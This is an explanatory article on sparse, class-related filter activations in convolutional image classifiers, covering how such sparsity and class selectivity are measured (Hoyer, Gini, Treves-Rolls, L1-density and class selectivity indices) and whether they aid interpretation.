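# Sparse, Class-Related Activations in Convolutional Networks: What They Mean, How They Are Measured and Whether They Aid Interpretation

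## What are class-related activations, and why might sparse ones be easier to interpret?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that sorts images into classes by comparing small patches of each image with patterns it has learned from examples. The network detects each pattern with a filter, and the strength of a filter's response to an image is its activation. Activations are class-related when they depend heavily on the class of the image, as when a filter responds strongly to aeroplanes and hardly at all to anything else. They are sparse when only a few filters respond strongly at a time. Some researchers train networks to produce activations with both properties because they expect this to make it easier for a person to work out why the network gives the answers it does.

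### From an image to a class score

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, such as aeroplanes. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced the residual network, or ResNet, a common network for such images.

The photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A filter in the first layer is a block of 27 weights (three pixels by three pixels by three colours). The network lays this block over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products. It then shifts the block by a pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. This operation, called convolution, produces a new grid of numbers, the filter's feature map, with high values where the image fits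 the filter's pattern and low values elsewhere.

The first layer has 16 filters, so it produces 16 feature maps. A filter in the next layer runs over all 16 maps at once, which lets it respond to combinations of the earlier patterns. Later layers have 32 filters each, then 64, while the maps shrink from 32×32 to 16×16 and then 8×8.

In this type of network, each convolution is followed by batch normalisation and then the ReLU function (rectified linear unit), according to *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018). Batch normalisation shifts and rescales the values to keep them in a steady range. ReLU replaces every negative value with zero and leaves the rest unchanged (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)), so activations after this step are never negative, and a filter's output can be exactly zero across an image. In ResNets, a shortcut also adds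 the input of each pair of layers to that pair's output, so a feature map near the end contains both what its own filter computed and what the shortcut carried over. Researchers still usually call the whole map the filter's response.

By the end of the convolutional layers, the aeroplane has become 64 feature maps of 8×8 values. Global average pooling now replaces each map with its mean. If $f_k(i,j)$ is the value of map $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $N$ is the number of positions, the pooled activation of filter $k$ is

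$$a_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} f_k(i,j).$$

The photograph is now represented by 64 numbers. Pooling discards location, so a filter that responds strongly in one corner can have the same pooled activation as one that responds weakly everywhere.

A linear layer turns the 64 numbers into ten class scores. *Staging Epileptogenesis with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), an application of the same design to brain recordings, writes the score of class $c$ as a weighted sum,

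$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, a_k,$$

and reads the weight $w_k^c$ as the importance of filter $k$ for class $c$. (Many networks also add a constant for each class.) The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by dividing $\exp(S_c)$ by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores.

This read-out contains a tiny fraction of the network's weights. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) reports that a 14-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 has 174,128 weights, with 640 in the final layer, one for each pair of a filter and a class. But everything the network has extracted from the photograph must pass through the 64 pooled activations to reach the ten scores, and the arithmetic after that point is simple enough to follow by hand. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) used this simplicity to trace a class score back to regions of the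 image, by applying the class's weights to the feature maps before pooling.

A filter's activation is how strongly it responds to an image, while its contribution to the weighted sum for a class score is that activation multiplied by the filter's weight for the class. Because activations cannot be negative, the sign of the contribution comes only from the weight. A highly active filter can therefore lower a class's score, or have no effect on it if the weight is zero.

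### The class-filter table

The class-filter table has ten rows, one per class, and 64 columns, one per filter. Each entry is a filter's pooled activation averaged over all the images of one class, such as aeroplanes. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, call each row the mean feature vector of its class. They also claim that a "sparse and highly class-related representation" makes a network easier to interpret.

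Here are two invented tables, cut down to three classes and four filters. The first is what one might find in an ordinary network.

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Ship | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The other belongs to a network with sparse, class-related activations.

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 |
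|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Ship | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Cat | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

Each column shows which classes a filter responds to, and each row shows which filters respond to a class. In the sparse table, filter 1 responds to aeroplanes, filter 4 to cats, and filter 2 to both aeroplanes and ships. In the ordinary table, no filter is tied to particular classes. The network can still be accurate, because the three rows differ and the linear layer can use these differences.

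The entries are means, so different patterns of response can produce the same value. A value of 0.5 might come from a filter that responds moderately to every aeroplane, or from one that responds strongly to a third of them and not at all to the rest.

Suppose an image of an aeroplane produces pooled activations of 1.6, 0.8, 0 and 0.1 in the sparse network, and the weights for "aeroplane" are 2.0, 1.0, −1.5 and −1.0. The contributions are 3.2, 0.8, 0 and −0.1, which give a score of 3.9. If the weights for "ship" are −1.5, 1.0, 2.0 and −1.0, the ship score is −1.7. Filters 2 and 4 contribute the same amount to both scores and filter 3 contributes nothing, so the whole difference comes from filter 1. Sparse activations are appealing because a decision like this could be explained in one sentence.

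### Filter-class entanglement

Liang and colleagues use the term "filter-class entanglement" for the many-to-many correspondence between filters and classes in ordinary convolutional networks, where each filter is used for many classes and each class relies on many filters. They rank it among the most critical obstacles to interpreting these networks. They think it is common because earlier work found that filters generally respond to a mixture of concepts, including objects and their parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours, so an accurate description of what one filter detects has to list many things.

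Much research on interpretation looks for the main pattern behind each filter in a network that has already been trained. Explanation applied after training is called "post hoc". Liang and colleagues object that it leaves the filters entangled, since a filter still responds to other things even when the main one is known. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, argue more generally that post-hoc methods struggle to capture faithfully how a trained network reaches its predictions. They review methods that instead build the means of explanation into the network itself.

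Liang and colleagues modify training by adding a learnable gate after the last convolutional layer. During part of training, the gate lets a filter's activation pass only for images of the filter's own class or classes. They took the idea from biology, where stem cells differentiate into specialised types, and they hope filters will specialise similarly. They use the last convolutional layer because filters that late in a network extract high-level features, which are the most likely to correspond to whole classes.

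In the ideal case they describe, every filter responds mainly to a single class. But several classes often share a high-level feature. Cars and trucks have a lot in common, as do ships and planes in images this small. They therefore relax the target to a filter that responds to one class or a few, like filter 2 in the sparse table.

### Local and distributed codes

The question of whether one unit should stand for one thing is much older than convolutional networks. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, define a local representation as one that uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps represent many entities. You can therefore interpret a single unit by itself in a local code, whereas in a distributed code you also need to know how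 active the other units are.

Neuroscience has a version of the local view. In 1972 Horace Barlow proposed that perceptions arise from the activity of a rather small number of neurons among a very large population of "predominantly silent cells" (quoted in *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*).

Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, compare a local code to a computer keyboard without its Shift and Control keys, on which each key produces one character. Such a code is easy to read, but it can't represent much. With N units that are either on or off, a local code distinguishes at most N items, whereas a dense code, which uses combinations of all the units, distinguishes 2^N. For 64 units, that is 64 items compared with roughly 18 billion billion. But decoding a dense code requires taking account of every unit. Foldiak and Endres favour sparse codes as a compromise.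 If exactly six of the 64 units are active at a time, about 75 million combinations are still possible, and each involves only six units.

How much these limits matter for class-specific filters depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, 64 filters are plenty for ten classes. Liang and colleagues also train a ResNet with 512 filters in its last convolutional layer on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. If each filter belonged to only one class, at least 488 classes would have none, so classes must share filters.

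Local codes have another disadvantage, which Hinton and colleagues illustrate with the example of learning that chimpanzees like onions. In a distributed code, the patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla overlap, so changing the connections that link chimpanzees with onions automatically raises the expectation that gorillas like onions too. With a separate unit for each animal, this doesn't happen without some extra mechanism. Hinton and colleagues also warn that a local code makes it easier for someone who has wired up a network by hand to think they understand its behaviour, but that this understanding "can often be illusory" if the behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

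*An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers's definition of a localist scheme, in which a unit codes for one familiar thing and does not directly contribute to representing anything else, and it is possible to interpret the output of a single unit. The definition combines a claim about what the unit responds to with a claim about what an observer can learn from it. Anyone arguing for class-specific filters has to show that the first leads to the second.

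### The argument in four premises

Liang and colleagues do not number the steps of their argument, which are spread over the introduction, the experiments and the conclusion of their paper. Put together and filled in where the paper leaves a step unstated, the case for sparse, class-related activations runs like this:

1. A filter tied to one class or a few can be given a short, correct description.
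2. An image that activates few filters can be explained by a short list of them.
3. The filters that are active on an image are the ones that decide the network's output.
4. People understand such filters better than they understand ordinary ones.

Premise 1 addresses entanglement. If filter 4 responds only to cats, "cat filter" is a short and accurate description of its behaviour. For the ordinary table, a short description of any filter would be wrong about most of the images that activate it. Supporting the premise requires measuring what each filter responds to, over many images and all the classes.

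Premise 2 concerns how many filters are active on a single image. Foldiak and Endres note that a sparse code can be stored as a short description, on average, if one records only which units are active. The premise applies the same idea to explanation, since a person describing how the network responded to a photograph can name the active filters and leave out the rest. To support the premise, researchers need to count the active filters for each image.

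Liang and colleagues come close to stating premise 3 when they write that the class is "mainly decided on which filters are most activated". Without this premise, a list of active filters would describe the network's internal activity but wouldn't explain its answer. A table of activations can't establish the premise, because the premise is about what the filters contribute to the answer. The evidence has to come from the weights of the linear layer or from ablation, which means setting a filter's output to zero and seeing what the network can no longer do.

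Premise 4 is about people. Liang and colleagues conclude that sparse and highly class-related representations give a model "better interpretability". If that means people understand the model better, then the relevant evidence is a test of whether their understanding improves.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because any one of them can fail while others hold. Liang and colleagues also train a ResNet with 2,048 filters in its last convolutional layer to recognise six kinds of animal. If the filters were divided evenly, each animal would have about 341. All of them could be class-specific, as premise 1 requires, and the explanation of one cat picture might still have more than 300 entries. A different network might activate only three filters per image, but each might respond to a mix of classes, making the list short but impossible to interpret. In another network, the most active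 filters might have weights close to zero, so a short and readable list would leave out whatever determined the answer. Even a list with none of these faults may not help much, because if every entry is "cat filter", a person learns little more from it than from the network's answer, "cat".

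## What does it mean for activations to be sparse per class, and how is it calculated?

Running a network on 10,000 test photographs produces a grid of pooled activations, with one row per photograph and one column per filter. A researcher can look for sparsity along a single row, down a single column, or in the averages that make up the class-filter table. A network can be sparse in one of these ways but not in another.

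### Per image, per filter and per class

Activations are sparse per image if a single photograph makes only a few filters respond, and sparse per filter if a filter responds to only a few photographs. Neuroscientists call these population sparseness and lifetime sparseness, respectively. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, measured both in ferrets and rats watching films. They used one formula, applying it across all the neurons at one moment for population sparseness and across all the moments for one neuron for lifetime sparseness. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* applies the same approach to the units of deep image networks, using their responses to 2,000 images from ImageNet.

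Population and lifetime sparseness don't always go together. According to Berkes and colleagues, their averages are identical if the neurons respond independently of one another, but real neurons don't. For example, if four filters all respond equally strongly to the same photograph in a hundred and ignore the other 99, each filter has high lifetime sparseness, but population sparseness is low for that photograph because every filter responds to it. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, which models how cells in the visual cortex acquire their preferences, reports that the two properties are surprisingly poorly correlated for some codes.

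Sparsity per class requires class labels, which neither of these measures uses. It is the sparsity of one row of the class-filter table, meaning that few filters have a high mean response to images of that class. Researchers who train "class-specific sparse filters" usually mean something like this. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (2025) explains the phrase as having very few filters responsible for representing each class. In *Elite BackProp*, Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021) use "class-wise activation sparsity" to mean that each class has a small set of filters that fire rarely but respond strongly to visual features of that class. Their description combines sparsity per class (a small set for each class) with sparsity per filter (they fire rarely).

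The choice between these properties depends on the purpose. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, gives the example of a doctor looking for disease patterns in a table of symptoms and patients. She might assume that each disease is rare among patients but causes many symptoms, so she would want sparsity across patients but not across symptoms. Hoyer points out that transposing the table swaps the two directions, so the doctor can't choose between them on mathematical grounds. The class-filter table has the same ambiguity, because it can be sparse along its rows or along its columns.

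### The formulas

The usual measures take a list of $n$ non-negative numbers, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and return a single number. The list can be one image's pooled activations, or a row or column of the class-filter table, so each formula can be used for all three kinds of sparsity.

The simplest measure of sparsity is the number of non-zero activations. Kim, Onweller and colleagues (2020), in *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding*, compared two ways of encoding charts and line graphs, each using 128 pattern detectors. For one image patch, five detectors in their sparse coding model gave non-zero responses. In an ordinary convolutional autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, all 128 did, so a count is enough to tell the two apart.

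But counting non-zero entries treats a tiny value the same as a huge one. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, consider this a serious fault and call the non-zero count "completely inappropriate" for noisy data. It is a particular problem for pooled activations. On an 8×8 feature map, a pooled activation is zero only if the filter outputs zero at all 64 positions, so one faint response anywhere makes the entry count as active. One remedy is to count only entries above a threshold, as Berkes and colleagues do in activity sparseness, which is one minus the fraction of neurons above the threshold. The result then depends on the threshold, which Hurley and Rickard regard as undesirable.

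The L1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values, $L_1 = \sum_i |x_i|$. It is popular as a training penalty because it is easy to minimise, but it is a poor measure of how sparse the entries are because it depends on their scale. Halving all of a network's pooled activations and doubling the weights of the linear layer halves the L1 norm, but it leaves every class score the same and makes no filter more selective. *DeepHoyer* (2019), which proposes sparsity penalties for neural networks, compares the L1 norm with a penalty based on Hoyer's measure. The L1 norm has a single minimum, where every entry is zero. The Hoyer penalty has its minima wherever only one entry is non-zero, and multiplying all the entries by a constant leaves it unchanged.

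Hoyer achieves this by comparing the L1 norm with the L2 norm, $L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}$. The ratio $L_1/L_2$ is 1 when a single entry is non-zero, and it rises to $\sqrt{n}$ when all the entries are equal. The Hoyer index converts this range into a scale from 0 to 1:

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - L_1/L_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}.$$

An index of 1 means that one entry holds everything, and 0 means that all the entries are equal.

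The Treves-Rolls measure comes from neuroscience. Berkes and colleagues use a version that also runs from 0 to 1:

$$TR = \frac{1 - \left(\sum_i x_i/n\right)^2 \big/ \left(\sum_i x_i^2/n\right)}{1 - 1/n}.$$

This compares the square of the mean with the mean of the squares. Multiplying the top and bottom by $n$ turns it into

$$TR = \frac{n - (L_1/L_2)^2}{n - 1},$$

which depends on the same ratio as the Hoyer index. For lists of the same length, the two measures therefore always produce the same ranking, although the values differ and the Treves-Rolls value is never the lower of the two. A paper that reports both has not confirmed its result with independent evidence.

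The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. The entries have to be in order from smallest to largest, $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$, and then

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{x_{(k)}}{L_1}\left(\frac{n - k + \tfrac12}{n}\right).$$

It is 0 when all the entries are equal and reaches its maximum, $1 - 1/n$, when only one of the $n$ entries is nonzero. The maximum is therefore 0.75 for four filters and 0.98 for 64.

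The two invented class-filter tables from the previous section can serve as a test. The aeroplane row was (0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6) in the ordinary table and (1.4, 0.9, 0, 0.1) in the sparse one. The last two columns below show the effect of doubling every entry in the sparse row and of replacing its 0.1 with zero.

| Measure | Ordinary row | Sparse row | Sparse row, doubled | Sparse row, 0.1 set to 0 |
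|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero entries | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Entries above 0.15 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| L1 norm | 2.7 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Treves-Rolls | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gini | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Hoyer | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The L1 norm is nearly the same for the two rows, even though their patterns are very different. Doubling the activations changes the L1 norm and the thresholded count but not the other four measures. Removing the small value reduces the non-zero count by one filter but changes the three indices only slightly.

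Small values can still matter if there are many of them. Suppose one of 64 filters has a pooled activation of 1 and the other 63 have 0.01 each. The non-zero count is 64, the same as for a completely uniform response. The Treves-Rolls measure is 0.97 and the Hoyer index is 0.91, so the response is very sparse by both measures. But the Gini index is only 0.60, because the 63 small values together make up 39% of the total. The measures differ in how much weight they give to many weak responses, and whether those responses can be ignored depends on the weights of the linear layer. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses the Hoyer index because rescaling doesn't affect it, but concedes that it arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity.

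Hurley and Rickard compare fifteen measures of sparsity against six criteria, most of them borrowed from the economics of inequality. For example, sparsity should fall when part of a large entry is moved to a smaller one, or when the same constant is added to every entry. It should rise when zeros are appended, and stay the same when every entry is multiplied by a constant. Only the Gini index meets all six criteria. The Hoyer index meets five, the non-zero count two and the L1 norm one.

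The criterion that the Hoyer index fails is that duplicating every entry in a list should not change its sparsity. A response of (1, 0, 0, 0) has a Hoyer index of 1, but adding an exact copy of each filter reduces this to 0.77, while the Gini index remains 0.75. Hurley and Rickard admit that this requirement is debatable. It makes no difference when the number of entries is fixed, but it matters when comparing a network of 64 filters with one of 512, since wider networks may well contain near-duplicates.

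### Three codes that are equally sparse per image

None of these formulas uses the image's class, unless the averages were calculated using the labels. Three hypothetical codes show what this leaves out. Each has four classes, four filters and 100 images per class, and each image activates exactly one filter, with a strength of 1.

In code A, each class has its own filter. In code B, filter 1 fires for every image and the others never fire. In code C, the images of each class are split evenly among the four filters, 25 to each. Code C might arise if the filters detected blue, green, brown and grey backgrounds, and these were equally common in every class.

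In code A, the rows of the class-filter table are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. In code B, every row is (1, 0, 0, 0), and in code C, every row is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The Hoyer indices are as follows.

| Hoyer index | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per image | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Per class (rows of the table) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Per filter, over the four classes (columns) | 1 | 0 for filter 1, undefined for the others | 0 |
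| Per filter, over all 400 images | 0.53 | 0 for filter 1, undefined for the others | 0.53 |

All three codes are perfectly sparse per image, but only code A is useful for classification. In code B the linear layer receives the same input for every image, and in code C the active filter is unrelated to the class, so the best possible accuracy with either code is 25%, the same as guessing.

Sparsity per class exposes the problem with code C but not the problem with code B, whose rows are as sparse as possible but identical. The two measures from neuroscience can't distinguish code A from code C, because in both codes each image activates one filter and each filter responds to a quarter of the images. The codes differ only in which images activate each filter, and seeing that difference requires the labels.

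No accurate network could use pure code B, but one could come close. Suppose the four rows are (5, 0.5, 0, 0), (5, 0, 0.5, 0), (5, 0, 0, 0.5) and (5, 0, 0, 0). If every image resembles the mean of its class, a linear layer can classify all the images correctly from filters 2, 3 and 4. Every row has a Hoyer index of at least 0.90, but nearly all of this sparsity comes from filter 1, which responds equally to everything and so can't help distinguish the classes. Judged only by its sparsity per class, this network would seem to use code A.

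Sparsity alone therefore does not show that activations are class-related. Sparse columns in the table come closest to showing it, because a column is sparse only when the filter responds mainly to a few classes. The class selectivity index, a common measure of how a filter relates to a class, also uses these columns.

Findings from neuroscience are another reason not to treat sparsity as a sign of a good code. Berkes and colleagues found that all three of their sparseness measures were higher in anaesthetised rats than in awake ones, and that the measures fell in ferrets as the animals grew up and gained visual experience. They concluded that the visual cortex does not actively maximise sparseness. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* complicates that conclusion, because it reports that these measures can also fall in a model that is learning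 a sparse code.

### L1-density

Liang and colleagues report a sparsity figure called L1-density, and it is a property of the gate matrix. The gate matrix $G$, which the network learns during training, has one row for each of the $C$ classes and one column for each of the $K$ filters. An entry of 1 lets the filter's activation pass in full for images of that class, and 0 blocks it. The L1-density is the sum of the entries divided by their number:

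$$\text{L1-density} = \frac{\lVert G \rVert_1}{CK}.$$

Lower values mean a sparser gate. As all the entries lie between 0 and 1, this is simply their average.

Two features of the training keep the L1-density within limits. The lower limit exists because every filter must have at least one class for which its gate is fully open. After each update, the algorithm divides each column by its largest entry, so the largest entry becomes 1. The sum of a column is then at least 1, the sum of all $K$ columns is at least $K$, and

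$$\frac{\lVert G \rVert_1}{CK} \ge \frac{K}{CK} = \frac{1}{C}.$$

The density equals $1/C$ only when every filter has one entry of 1 and zeros everywhere else, which is Liang and colleagues' ideal case.

The upper limit comes from a penalty that applies whenever the sum of the entries exceeds a number $g$, which the researcher chooses. If the penalty is strong enough, training will have pushed the sum down to $g$ or below by the time it converges, and then

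$$\frac{\lVert G \rVert_1}{CK} \le \frac{g}{CK}.$$

Unlike the lower limit, this limit depends on successful training. The sum can't be smaller than $K$, so $g$ can't be either.

Liang and colleagues report densities for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and six animal classes from PASCAL VOC 2010, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. Multiplying each density by the number of classes gives the average column sum, which is roughly the number of classes for which an average filter's gates are open.

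| Dataset | C | K | 1/C | g/(CK) | L1-density | Average column sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 64 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1000 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 512 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0016 | 1.6 |
| PASCAL VOC | 6 | 2,048 | 0.1667 | 0.2 | 0.1996 | 1.2 |

Densities from datasets with different numbers of classes shouldn't be compared directly. The ImageNet gate appears to be over a hundred times sparser than the PASCAL VOC gate mostly because ImageNet has many more classes. Per filter, the ImageNet gate is less sparse.

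For CIFAR-10 the two limits are equal, so $g$ was equal to $K$. A density of 0.1000 then leaves almost no room for classes to share filters. But Liang and colleagues also report that, in an analysis of 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, classes shared about four of the 64 filters. If only two classes fully used each of those four filters, the density would be 68/640, or about 0.106.

The density also does not show how the filters are distributed among the classes. If all 64 filters belonged only to the aeroplane class, the aeroplane row would be completely full, but every column would still sum to 1 and the density would still be 0.1.

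More importantly, L1-density measures the gate and not the activations. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues set the gate by hand and kept it fixed throughout training. They gave each of the ten classes six filters of its own and let all the classes share the remaining four. The gate's entries sum to 60 + 40 = 100, so its L1-density was already 100/640, or about 0.156, before the network had processed any images.

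The gate is also absent at test time, so a filter can respond to any image, including images of classes for which its gate was closed during training. Training may well discourage such responses, but checking whether it does requires measuring the activations. The density can't be compared with that of an ordinarily trained network either, because such a network has no gate.

Liang and colleagues provide some evidence about the activations themselves. For the network with the fixed gate, they clustered the images' pooled activations and plotted the centre of each cluster. The centres showed nearly the same blocks of filters as the gate. This suggests that the activations followed the gate in that network, but the plot does not measure how sparse they were. Computing a Hoyer or Gini index for each row of the class-filter table, for networks with and without the gate, would test the claim of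 sparsity directly.

### Choices that change the result

Calculating such an index requires several decisions, some of which can reverse a comparison. The most obvious is the choice of threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, the ordinary aeroplane row has four active filters and the sparse row has two. With a threshold of 0.65, both have two. There is no standard value. Berkes and colleagues set the threshold for their model at one standard deviation of the activity, while *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* uses four spikes for its recordings of groups of neurons. Thresholds also matter when researchers extract "if-then" rules from a network, because they must first convert each filter's output to 0 or 1. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* points out that this conversion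 loses information when the network was not trained for it.

Sparsity also depends on the layer. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, calculated the Hoyer index at successive layers of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and found that contributions were sparser than activations at every layer and grew sparser with depth. In any ResNet, a filter's output can also be measured either before or after the network adds the shortcut. If the shortcut added 0.5 to every entry of the sparse aeroplane row, the Hoyer index would drop from 0.56 to 0.23, although the differences between the filters would not change.

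Pooling can hide sparsity or create it. Averaging an 8×8 map gives 0.1 whether the map has a single response of 6.4 and zeros elsewhere or a response of 0.1 at every position. Taking the maximum would give 6.4 for the first map and 0.1 for the second. In Kim and colleagues' model, five of 128 detectors were active for one patch, but the model produces activations at 1,024 positions in each image. If different detectors were active at different positions, all 128 could have non-zero pooled activations, and the image as a whole would not look sparse.

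Every index can change when the filters are rescaled separately rather than all by the same factor. Berkes and colleagues divide each neuron's firing rate by its typical size (the square root of its mean square over time) before they calculate population sparseness, so that a few very active neurons don't dominate. The same step turns the row (5, 0.5, 0, 0) in the near-copy of code B into (1, 2, 0, 0). Its Hoyer index falls from 0.91 to 0.66, but its largest entry now belongs to the filter that identifies the class. The rescaled values are better for finding what distinguishes the classes and the original values for finding which filters are most active, so a paper needs to state which it used.

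The Hoyer, Gini and Treves-Rolls measures are undefined for a filter that never activates, or for an image that activates no filters, because their formulas divide zero by zero. Berkes and colleagues discard moments when no neuron was active. In code B, discarding the inactive filters would leave only filter 1, with an index of 0, whereas counting them as perfectly sparse would raise the average to 0.75.

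Sparsity per filter also depends on the dataset, and a filter can look more selective just because the dataset has more classes. In code A, every filter is perfectly class-specific, yet its index over the 400 images is only 0.53 because it responds to a quarter of them. With many images split equally among ten classes, such a filter would score about 0.68, and with 1,000 classes about 0.97.

One can average a class's activations over its images and then measure sparsity, or measure the sparsity of each image and then average the results. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* takes the second approach, averaging the population sparseness of 1,000 individual image patches. The first approach gives sparsity per class, which tends to be lower than sparsity per image. For non-negative activations, the L1 norm of the class mean equals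 the mean of the images' L1 norms, but the L2 norm of the class mean is at most the mean of their L2 norms. The Hoyer index of the class mean therefore can't exceed the average index of the images, if that average weights each image in proportion to its L2 norm. So if the class mean is very sparse, the images must also be sparse on this weighted average, but sparse images can have a class mean that isn't sparse.

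A class can also have a low index because its images vary. Suppose a layer has four filters, and half of the aeroplane photographs activate only filter 1 while the other half activate only filter 2. Each photograph then has a Hoyer index of 1, but the class's mean activation has an index of 0.59, even if no other class activates either filter.

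## How is the link between a filter and a class measured?

The simplest measure of class-relatedness uses only a filter's column in the class-filter table. Other measures use the individual images from which the table's averages were computed.

### The class selectivity index

Morcos, a researcher at DeepMind, and his co-authors adapted this index from neuroscience, in Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They start from the filter's column of class means, calculated on the test images. If $\mu_{max}$ is the highest class mean and $\mu_{-max}$ is the mean over all the other classes, the index is

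$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}.$$

The score is 0 if the filter's mean response is the same for every class, and 1 if only one class activates the filter. In the invented sparse table from the first section, filter 3, which responds only to ships, scores 1. Filters 1 and 4 score 0.93 and 0.94, and filter 2, which responds to aeroplanes and ships, scores 0.33. The four filters in the ordinary table score between 0.10 and 0.29.

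Versions of the index differ. *Feature contamination* (2024) compares the best class with the mean of all classes, including the best one. It also uses absolute values in the denominator, which keep the index from exceeding 1 when activations can be negative. With this version, a filter that responds to only one class out of ten scores 0.82 instead of 1.

The number of classes has a much larger effect. Suppose a filter responds equally to two classes, with a mean of $m$, and not at all to the others. The best class has a mean of $m$, and the remaining $C-1$ classes have an average of $m/(C-1)$, so

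$$SI = \frac{1 - \frac{1}{C-1}}{1 + \frac{1}{C-1}} = \frac{C-2}{C}.$$

If a filter responds equally to two classes and not at all to the others, the index is 0.8 with 10 classes and 0.998 with 1,000. The index is higher with 1,000 classes because the second class is only one of 999 in the average, rather than one of 9. More generally, if the filter responds equally to only $k$ of $C$ classes, the index is $(C-k)/(C+k-2)$.

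| Classes the filter responds to | Index with 10 classes | Index with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.385 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.982 |
| 50 | – | 0.906 |
| 100 | – | 0.820 |

The index separates one-class filters from two-class filters quite well on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on ImageNet, where a filter shared by 50 classes still scores above 0.9.

The index also depends only on means. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test photographs of aeroplanes. Suppose a filter has a pooled activation of 10 on 100 of them, perhaps those with visible propellers, and 0 on every other image. Its mean is 1 for aeroplanes and 0 for every other class, so its index is 1, the maximum. A filter with an activation of 1 on every aeroplane and 0 on every other image gets the same score. Calling the first filter an "aeroplane filter" would be misleading, because it is inactive on nine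 in ten aeroplanes. A filter can also score highly while responding to other classes. If the first filter also had an activation of 10 on five test images from each of the other nine classes, its index would still be 0.90.

The class selectivity index, like the Hoyer index, falls when a ResNet's shortcut adds a constant to a filter's activations. Adding 0.5 to every activation of filter 1 in the sparse table would lower its class selectivity index from 0.93 to 0.55.

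Morcos and colleagues note another limitation of the index, which is that a unit with a little information about every class would score low. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information. By either measure, selectivity was a poor predictor of how much removing a unit harmed the network. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added the index to the training objective to test whether networks need selective units.

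### Measures that use a filter's top images

Instead of averaging over a whole class, a researcher can look at the images that activate a filter most and check which classes they come from. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, turn this into an index. For each filter they take the images whose activation is at least 70% of the filter's maximum, up to a limit of 100. They weight each image by its activation relative to that maximum, and calculate each class's share of the total weight. $M$ is the smallest number of classes whose shares add up to a threshold fixed in advance. With $N$ images in the set, the index is

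$$\gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1}.$$

The index is 1 if a single class accounts for enough of the weight, and 0 if every image is needed and each comes from a different class. Usefully, the calculation also identifies the $M$ classes, so a filter shared by three classes comes with a list of all three. Rafegas and colleagues applied the index to VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They found highly selective filters well before the final layers, including one for digital clocks in the second layer, one for cardoons (a thistle-like plant) in the third and one for ladybirds in the fifth.

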